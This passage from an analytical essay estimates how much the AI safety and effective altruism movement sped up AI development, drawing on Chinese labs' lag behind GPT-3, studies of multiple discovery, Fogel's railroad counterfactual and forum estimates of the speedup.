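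The role of money is harder to judge. American companies now have far more of it. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites the Stanford index's figure of $285.9 billion for their private AI investment. But a lack of money can't have stopped China's largest companies in 2020. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, spent a billion yuan (about $155 million) on its 2021 cluster, about 13 times Rethink Priorities' estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run. Liang said that companies such as ByteDance and Tencent had plenty of capital, but that China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise very talented people.

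Some of those people were in America. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as US institutions.

### What would Chinese labs have started on their own?

The seven-month gap measures how long Chinese labs take to follow American ones, so it doesn't show that the world would have had the same models seven months later without the American labs. Chinese labs can see that a method works before they pay for it, read how it works, and sometimes train on the American model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation.

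Chinese developers took 16 months to match GPT-3's training compute, even with OpenAI's paper to work from. That gap is more useful as a minimum, because they would presumably have taken longer if nobody in the West had built such a model. But China was short of chips and talent, and an equally cautious country without those shortages might have followed faster.

How Chinese labs behaved before GPT-3 is the best clue to what they would have done alone. Google released BERT in October 2018, and Baidu released its own version, the first ERNIE, about six months later. BERT was obviously useful to a search company. GPT-2 came out four months after BERT and had no such obvious use, and no Chinese lab built anything comparable for nearly two years. Baidu's researchers in California had measured the scaling curves in 2017, but the company still didn't commit to building a giant model.

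Like Google, the Chinese companies quickly adopted language models that improved their products and hesitated to spend heavily on one that might not. China's experience supports the view that commercial demand alone would have produced good speech recognition, good face recognition and language models like BERT, but not the view that it would have produced GPT-3 by 2020 or soon after.

Liang might have been an exception. He was buying chips before GPT-3, wanted to build AGI and didn't need investors. But he had only 1,000 chips in 2019, and by his own account GPT-3 showed him which direction to take. Judging from a handful of companies, Chinese labs without any Western example would probably have built something like GPT-3 two to four years after OpenAI did. This doesn't change the earlier estimate of a one- or two-year delay without OpenAI, because Google or DeepMind would most likely have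 built it first.

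## How long do discoveries usually wait for a second discoverer?

When scientists race for the same result, they usually finish within months of each other. But for most discoveries, no one else is close, and a second discoverer might take decades to appear. The delays estimated so far, such as one or two years for GPT-3, depend on guesses about what a few companies would have done. Research on repeated discoveries in other fields offers a check on those guesses.

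### Lists of discoveries made twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railroads and electric motors existed, the electric railroad was bound to follow. They concluded that inventions are inevitable when the preconditions are in place, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

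Kelly mentions three cases in chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, where the rivals were only about a month apart. For the list as a whole, Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* says only that most rivals made their discoveries within the same decade. A decade is too coarse a measure to help much here, since less than eight years separate AlexNet from GPT-3.

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle multiple. He had collected 264 cases of multiple discovery, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, so later scientists made them again without knowing he had made them first.

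Cavendish's case is unusually useful because his unpublished work had almost no effect on anyone else. The time until someone else made the same discovery is close to the delay we want to measure. That time could be long. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and a fair number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. People who call an invention inevitable often check only whether the tools existed.

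The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the same idea to famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He concluded from surveys of hundreds of important technologies that almost all of them were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. The patent law blog Written Description (2011) summarises several of his cases. Thomas Edison, for example, found a better filament for a light bulb that Sawyer and Mann had already developed.

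"Nearly the same time" can mean within hours, in the same year or in the same decade. Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Potter also lists the integrated circuit, which two inventors patented in 1959, and the jet engine, for which he gives only the decade.

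Lemley admits some exceptions, such as penicillin and the photocopier, and observes that inventions with no rival often come from an accident or an experimental error. This makes sense, because other people are unlikely to be seeking a result that even the discoverer didn't expect.

Howells and Katznelson argue in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011) that Lemley got the facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that he meant inventors both race against each other and build on each other's work. But a rival who built on the first inventor's work might have taken much longer without it, so a short gap between them can make the first inventor look easier to replace than they were.

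### Races to the same protein

Structural biology has better data. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The structure stays secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If a second team uploads a structure of the same protein during that time, it must have finished without seeing the first team's result.

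*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 such races in the records from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, and a team in Leiden were both studying an enzyme bound to its partner protein. The Leiden team collected its data seven months before the Irvine team, but Irvine uploaded its structure one week earlier. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June 2013 and Leiden's on 21 August, so without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public nine weeks later.

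On average, the losing team's structure came out a little over four months (0.36 years) after the winner's. Hill and Stein left out races with gaps under two weeks, which raises the average. The database also releases every structure a year after upload, even if no paper has appeared, which lowers it.

They also studied teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival beat them. These teams took much longer to release their own, 2.13 years on average. This overstates how long the world would have waited without the winner, because many losing teams added experiments to make their papers different. But they could also use the winner's structure as a template, and the average leaves out teams that gave up, both of which make it shorter.

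These teams had collected their data an average of 1.6 years before they lost. Teams that had already uploaded a structure took about 2.1 years from collecting the data to releasing the structure. At that pace, the losing teams would have finished about half a year after the winner. They probably would have taken longer than that, so half a year to a year is a safer guess.

Researchers overestimated how likely their rivals were to beat them. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average saw a 27% chance of being beaten between submission and publication. The real figure was about 3%. David Luan feared, while he was at OpenAI, that Google would build GPT-3 first, and he may have overestimated that risk too.

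Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, looked for simultaneous discoveries across the life sciences. He reasoned that two papers probably report the same discovery if later authors keep citing them together in one bracket. According to *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's review of this research, Bikard's program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers. The paired papers had similar wording and came out close together, often back to back in the same issue of a journal.

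Bikard's method is good at finding near ties but can't show how long discoveries usually wait. Scientists would seldom cite a paper as the equal of one published five years earlier, so the method would miss the pair. The method also requires that papers have several citations and that enough of the citing articles be available in full text. Clancy therefore doesn't use the pairs to estimate how common simultaneous discovery is.

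### Discoveries with no rival

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected only discoveries that had a second discoverer, so we can't tell from their lists how many had none. To find out, researchers have to start from all discoveries in a field and count those with a second discoverer. Clancy reviewed several attempts to do this and concluded that a typical scientific project has about a 2–3% chance of losing to a rival. For American patents, he calculated that formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of applications.

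Clancy then asked what would happen if the only known discoverer gave up. If someone else has the same chance p of making the discovery every year, then

chance that nobody has made it after t years = (1 − p)^t

Clancy uses a 2–3% chance of a second discovery each year for ordinary ideas, and 10% to illustrate important ones. The table adds a case with a 50% chance each year and shows how long each case takes to reach a 50% chance overall.

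| Chance of a second discovery each year | Chance that nobody makes it in 20 years | Years until a second discovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 50% | almost zero | 1 |

So a typical delay of one year requires far more competition than an average discovery has, and more than Clancy assumes even for an important one. But the calculation probably overestimates the waits for deep learning. It uses the same chance of rediscovery every year, but cheaper chips made many experiments easier each year. The most important problems also attract many more people. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many entries as the typical one.

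Wars and closed borders provide another test, because they kept scientists from reading each other's work. After the First World War broke out, the topics of papers on the two sides grew further apart each year. During the Cold War, a problem stumped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

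Clancy concludes that ideas are most at risk of a long wait when they turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, may be an example. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter's point that its ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Yet two physicists in Moscow independently developed the same device at about the same time as Townes. A short gap between discoverers therefore doesn't show that the discovery came as early as it could have.

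### Who would have paid?

A second discovery shows that an idea was available to others, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build it. The jet engine is an example. Frank Whittle applied for a British patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry wasn't interested, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he couldn't afford the £5 fee. In Germany, the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel paid for Hans von Ohain's engine, and a plane powered by it flew in August 1939. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941. Most of the wait after 1930 was for money and engineering.

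Potter counts an invention as multiple even if the rival made a serious attempt and failed, as Haber and Bosch's rivals did when they tried to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. A failed attempt is fair evidence that others were interested, but it doesn't show when anyone else would have succeeded or whether they would have kept paying for the work.

Many historians thought that American growth in the nineteenth century had depended on railroads. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what would have been lost without them. He asked how much more it would have cost to move the same farm goods in 1890 by the next best means, which was boats on rivers, lakes and canals, with wagons to reach them. He called this extra cost the social saving of the railroads.

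Boat rates were lower than rail rates for long-distance shipments of farm goods between regions. Fogel then added the costs that the boat rates didn't include.

| Cost of using boats instead of trains in 1890 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Lost and damaged cargo | 6 |
| Moving goods between boats and other transport | 16 |
| Extra wagon journeys | 23 |
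| Slower trips and frozen waterways in winter | 48 |
| Canal building costs not covered by the charges | 18 |
| **Total** | **73** |

The total was about 0.6% of the country's yearly output. The loss was larger for short trips from farms to local markets, because many farms were a long way from water. But Fogel worked out where Americans could have dug about 5,000 more miles of canals, which would have reduced the loss.

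Extending the estimate to all freight gives a loss of roughly 5% of output. The American economy was growing by about 4% a year, so without railroads it would have reached its 1890 size later by

ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(1.04) ≈ 1.3 years

Critics objected that Fogel compared costs in a single year and left out much of railroads' effect on other industries and later inventions. They also doubted that boats could have carried so much more cargo at the same prices. Both objections would apply to a similar estimate for AI, since removing a lab would change what other labs learn and what they pay for chips. But such estimates can also err in the other direction, since Fogel thought that inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner without railroads.

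Competition over research ideas in deep learning resembled the protein races, because many groups were working on the same known problems, could test ideas with fairly modest resources and wanted to publish first. Others had trained convolutional networks on graphics chips before AlexNet, and two groups reported the scaling law before OpenAI did. For ideas like these, a delay of a few months to two years fits the evidence from other fields.

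OpenAI's decision to spend so much of its money on one language model is less like these cases, because even Google, which could afford it, had not done the same. We can't use the measured gaps between discoverers to estimate how long another company would have taken to make that decision. We have to ask, as Fogel did, what the next most willing company would have built and when it could have afforded to. The price of the experiment fell quickly, which gave AI an advantage over the jet engine.

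## How large are the published estimates, and do they hold up?

Published estimates of how much the AI risk movement sped up AI range from a few days to three years. Each covers only one part of the movement's influence, such as a single lab or product, and most are quick guesses from online discussions. The low end of the largest estimate is plausible, but the high end is hard to support. A head start also tends to shrink over time, because a field that begins late has better chips and can partly catch up.

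The largest estimate is from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed on an online forum in 2023 that people at OpenAI with "EA/longtermist motivations" had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. EA stands for effective altruism, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. The table compares his estimate with the others.

| Who and when | What is removed | What would come later | Delay | Basis |
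|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | AGI | A few days | A guess at his share of the field's progress |
| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks | Investors would soon have noticed anyway |
| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks, before he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half | About $10 billion of extra investment, aimed more directly at AGI than most |
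| A forum commenter, 2023 | Anthropic | Transformative AI | 3–5 months | Less competition for OpenAI |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws | A match for either one | 6 months (1–18) | Judgement about rival labs |
| Pichai, 2026 | ChatGPT | A public chatbot from Google | About 9 months | His memory of Google's plans |
| Cottier, 2022 | GPT-3 | A model like GPT-3 | 11 months (5–17) | Trends in compute and one researcher's opinion |
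| Greenblatt, 2023 | Effective altruists and longtermists on OpenAI's staff | AGI | 6 months to 3 years | None given |

Scott Alexander's gaps of four and thirty years are invented, so they don't belong in the table. Cottier's estimate uses the most data, but it compares GPT-3 with what experts would have expected, which is not quite the same as comparing it with a world without OpenAI.

### Could OpenAI's staff have saved three years?

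Greenblatt gave his estimate during an argument about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Another commenter worried that the grant could have done more harm than good even if it had sped up the race to build AI by only 0.001%. Greenblatt thought the real figure was probably far higher, but that the money mattered much less than the people. He also pointed out that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant.

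Greenblatt had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was defending the grant and called it quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made. But he didn't show how he got his figure, and he admitted that he tended to estimate a bigger speedup than other people he talked to. He also didn't say what the staff would have done instead. If they had gone to Google Brain, the loss to the field would have been much smaller than if they had left AI.

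One way to test the figure is to work out how late spending on computing would have to be to produce it. In the same comments, Greenblatt wrote that "if the compute is there, the AGI will come". He thought that if people had impossibly powerful chips, AGI would very likely arrive within two years, though he put the chance that a specific plan using only 2013 methods would work at just 50%. If he is right, OpenAI's staff could bring AGI forward mainly by getting companies to spend more on computing sooner. By the earlier calculation, each year's delay in spending delays progress by roughly six to nine months. Spending would therefore have to be 8 to 12 months late to delay progress by six months, and four to six years late to delay it by three years.

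The estimate of eight to twelve months is plausible. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj quotes Karen Hao's account of the decision to train GPT-3. OpenAI had already built a model modestly larger than GPT-2, and many of its researchers doubted that Dario Amodei's plan for a far bigger one would work. Some argued that scaling up gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Without Amodei, OpenAI might have spent another year on models of intermediate size.

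An estimate of four to six years is much harder to believe. It implies that, without the movement, nobody would have used as much compute as OpenAI used on GPT-3 until 2024 or later, but Google had already used a third as much on its Meena chatbot by January 2020. Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford would presumably still have been at OpenAI, since neither got his interest in large networks from the movement.

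Another check is Christiano's guess that his own work had saved a few days. If 50 safety-minded people at OpenAI had each saved four days, the total would be 200 days, or six to seven months. Reaching three years would take more than 270 such people. A few, such as Amodei, surely had a larger effect than Christiano, and a team can achieve more than its members would separately. Even so, the result fits the bottom of Greenblatt's range much better than the top.

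### Does founding a lab count?

Christiano had already made a more general version of his argument in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session. He wrote that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be "a small part of that effort". He thought most people who worry about doing harm by accident overestimate how easily they could change the world.

Someone replied that this might not hold for people who are right about AI when most of the field is wrong. If safety researchers foresee something important about how AI will develop, a few of them could contribute as much as a far larger group of ordinary researchers. The commenter also thought that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious his ideas were to others.

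In 2026, two people debated the same question on LessWrong. One argued that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for "a huge proportion" of the previous decade's progress, and that both companies had very close ties to safety researchers. The other largely agreed about the past, arguing that the safety community had done only a small share of all the work on making AI more capable, but a much larger share of the work by people who expected AGI, because most machine learning researchers had not taken AGI seriously. In this view, that was how the community came to help create the labs. The second participant thought that one more person joining the field because of safety worries would now speed it up much less, since many researchers have come to expect AGI.

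The first participant doubted this, since many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable. People who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like show the field what to build next, and often go on to build it. The participant believed that Anthropic's staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did, and that this had helped Anthropic catch up from far behind. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic also had several leaders of the GPT-3 project and a lot of money.

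The two participants still disagreed about how to count the labs, and neither offered a number. The first wanted to count helping to create an AGI lab as work on AI capabilities. By that measure, they argued, the safety community had done a very significant part of all capabilities work in the past decade, and any estimate that ignored this would be badly wrong.

An invented example shows how much depends on the counting. Suppose that people in the movement personally did 2% of the research behind ten years of progress. Without them, the rest of the field would need

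10 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 10.2 years

which is a delay of about two and a half months. Now suppose that the labs they helped to start did 30% of the research. If all of that disappears, the same progress takes

10 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 14.3 years

and the delay is more than four years. But most of the labs' researchers would have worked somewhere else. If they had achieved two-thirds as much there, the field would lose only 10% of its research, and the delay would be

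10 ÷ 0.90 − 10 ≈ 1.1 years

The movement should get credit only for what the labs added beyond what the same people would have done elsewhere. Crediting it with everything the labs did makes the estimate far too high, and leaving them out makes it far too low.

### The case for almost no effect

Some people think that even this addition was close to zero. A commenter quoted in *The AI people have been right a lot*, a 2026 forum discussion, saw a good argument that AI would have developed in much the same way without effective altruists or safety researchers. The commenter reasoned that companies would have had to do safety work anyway, since customers don't want a product that nobody understands. That may be right about safety research, but it has little bearing on how soon anyone would have funded a very large language model.

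Christiano relied on a similar idea when he argued that other people would soon have developed RLHF. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture called it dangerous to argue that pushing AI forward hardly matters if others will soon do the same. Conjecture answered that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, so a good opportunity can go unused for years, even if it looks obvious afterwards.

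Both arguments fit part of the history. Competition was heavy in image recognition in 2012 and in chatbots after 2022, and rivals followed quickly. In 2019 there was little competition to build a giant language model, and the companies that could afford one hesitated. Conjecture's objection is therefore strongest for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and weaker once several companies were spending heavily.

The more serious charge against the movement often rests only on who gets credit for an advance. henryaj credits early effective altruists with RLHF and with working out scaling laws, and thinks that without those laws companies would not have wanted to fund training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. He concedes that all this might have happened without them. The record is clearer for scaling laws, because two other groups published similar laws before OpenAI did.

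### Why the figures can't be added

Adding up the estimates doesn't give a meaningful total for the whole movement, mostly because it counts the same events several times. Greenblatt's figure for OpenAI's staff, Cottier's for GPT-3, Habryka's for ChatGPT and the forum commenter's for Anthropic sum to between 16 months and just over five years. But safety-minded staff helped to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so Greenblatt's figure should already include much of what Cottier and Habryka were measuring. It should also include Christiano's few days.

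Some of the counterfactuals also contradict each other, so their estimated delays can't meaningfully be added together. If Anthropic had never existed, Amodei and his colleagues would most likely have stayed at OpenAI, but Greenblatt's estimate removes people like them from OpenAI.

The estimates also refer to different milestones. Cottier's 11 months is the gap between GPT-3's release in 2020 and the date when experts would have expected such a model. Greenblatt, Christiano and Habryka discussed the arrival of AGI, which had not happened when they wrote. Pichai's nine months refers to the launch of a product that Google already had in a laboratory version. Converting one kind of delay into another requires knowing how much of a head start at one milestone remains at a later one.

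The range of the estimates is also a poor measure of the real uncertainty, because most of the people who made them belong to the same small community, read the same forums and may share the same mistakes.

### Would a late start have been made up?

The supply of chips, factories, data centres and trained engineers grows even while nobody is using them for large AI models. When somebody does try, they can start with a bigger model than a pioneer could have afforded, and then scale up faster than the pioneer did. A participant in one online discussion recalled that OpenAI staff often made this point in the company's early days. They worried about a "hardware overhang", in which slow AI development would leave people able to suddenly run AI on far more hardware once they built it. Some saw this as a reason to work on AI sooner.

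In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano applied similar reasoning to his own work, arguing that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then faster and more abrupt. If that is right, the people who sped up AI early advanced it by less than it seemed.

The effect on dates depends on how fast a late starter can grow. Suppose that a company spends $10 million on a training run in 2020, and that spending on the largest runs then grows 2.5× a year. In the counterfactual, nobody spends $10 million until 2022. By then the original path would have reached $62.5 million, so spending is 6.25 times too low. In logarithms the shortfall is

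2 × ln(2.5) ≈ 1.83

If spending in the counterfactual also grows 2.5× a year, it stays two years behind for ever. If it grows 4× a year, the gap closes by ln(4) − ln(2.5) ≈ 0.47 each year, and it disappears after

1.83 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 3.9 years

| Years after the late start | Spending as a share of the original path | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.5 |
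| 3.9 | 100% | 0 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3× a year instead of 4×, closing the gap takes ten years. The example also counts only spending, while the effective-compute formula adds growth from chips and algorithms, so AI progress would be less than two years behind even at the start.

Faster growth is plausible because waiting makes the same experiment cheaper. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much computing after two years, so more companies can afford a large run and fewer managers have to be convinced. Model sizes can also jump, as they did in China when Huawei released PanGu-α. But Huawei could see from GPT-3 that the method worked, and if every lab had been late, nobody would have had such an example.

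### How much of a head start survives?

In 2023, a commenter who disagreed with Conjecture thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced at that point would bring the later, most powerful systems forward by only half a year. If AI looked better, money, chips, trained people and products would all arrive a little sooner, but not a full year sooner, because they also take time to build up.

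As an example, the same commenter suggested that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the world might have reached the AI of 2023 in about 2018, five years early. Progress after GPT-3 would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easiest improvements and started paying for large training runs. No one in 2010 could have paid for that much computing, but the example illustrates how a head start could shrink, in this case by half in eight years. The commenter expected simple techniques such as RLHF to leave an especially small head start, because a field that came to them late could add them quickly.

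Another participant described two simple models with opposite implications. In one, an underlying trend depends only on the date and each new technology arrives close to that trend, so an unusually early advance doesn't affect later progress. In the other, advances arrive at random and build on each other, so an early advance permanently brings forward everything after it. The participant's group had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards, which favours the second model. However, the work was unpublished and used a small dataset without careful statistics. The participant's best guess was something in between, with a limited stock of possible advances that shrinks as researchers find them.

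A reply on Conjecture's side went further and questioned whether the field would have found the same path. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have kept building systems from many small specialised networks, or returned to programs that follow hand-written rules. The delay could then have grown over time instead of shrinking. Researchers seem unlikely to have continued that way for long, because Google already had the transformer and BERT and was building larger language models for its own products. But it could have taken a year or two longer for anyone to commit to much larger models.

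Someone objected in another discussion that closing an overhang early can also speed up what comes next. Impressive demonstrations attract money, and researchers who get a new model sooner have longer to learn from it. Both happened with GPT-3. So even if a field that started later would have caught up to GPT-3's level, the early start may have left a lasting gain in experience.

### A quiet world that catches up

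One forum essay describes the catch-up story in detail. In its imagined world, Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. AlexNet still wins the ImageNet contest, but companies take years longer to buy chips and build larger networks. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research, and reinforcement learning is a tool for managing traffic and advertising auctions.

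In this world, the transformer still comes out of work on machine translation. The first large language models appear as dull cloud services, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability, and by 2025 companies across the economy use them to answer customers and write purchasing emails. Companies don't spend much on training with human preferences because they can block bad outputs with filters. Hobbyists first find that training much larger models on more data works very well, and the big firms quietly copy them. By the start of 2027, the firms are putting billions of dollars into models on modern hardware and have mostly caught up with a world where scaling began years earlier. The author expects a slower rise followed by a "far more explosive ending".

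The essay responds to people who blame Yudkowsky and the effective altruists for speeding up AI. It argues that discovering scaling late leads by default to faster progress afterwards, but it also concedes that "none of this is evidence" and calls the argument merely a story. Even taken at face value, the story implies that the movement brought the language models of the early 2020s forward by years, and that only later milestones would arrive at about the same time without it.

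Some of the story's numbers are reasonable. In the story, training a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars shortly before the final surge, instead of a hundred million or more. If that happens in 2026, about four years after OpenAI trained GPT-4, chips getting cheaper at the recent rate would cut the cost from $100 million to about $20 million. To reach $5 million, better algorithms would have to cut it by another factor of four, which is about 1.4× a year. Researchers measured a faster rate, 1.6× a year, with model size and data held fixed.

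The surge itself is much less believable. Going from $5 million to, say, $2 billion is a 400-fold increase, which at the real growth rate of 3.5× a year would take

ln(400) ÷ ln(3.5) ≈ 4.8 years

The firms in the story seem to do it in about a year, though the author doesn't date every step and the billions may cover several models. They would have the money, but they would also need enough chips, and the author has to invent an event to supply them. In reality only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, supply problems during the pandemic and pressure from European regulators lead ASML to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and others, so there is plenty of production capacity when demand rises.

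Without that invention, a field that had fallen behind would run into shortages as it tried to catch up. A new chip factory takes years to build, a large data centre may wait years for power, and more money can't quickly shorten either delay. The rush to buy chips after ChatGPT kept their prices high, and trying to make up several lost years at once would probably have pushed prices even higher.

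If the field had developed later, the chips available to it would also have been somewhat worse than the ones we have, because demand for AI drove part of their improvement. A company starting two years late would have gained less than two years' worth of improvement in AI chips.

Skilled people are just as hard to get quickly, as Microsoft found when it tried to copy BERT. If every company had been late, there would have been fewer experienced engineers to hire.

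These limits make a complete recovery within four years unlikely, but a partial one would require less growth in spending. To make up one of the two lost years in that time, spending would have to grow about 3.1× a year instead of 2.5×. Spending on the largest training runs has recently grown faster than that.
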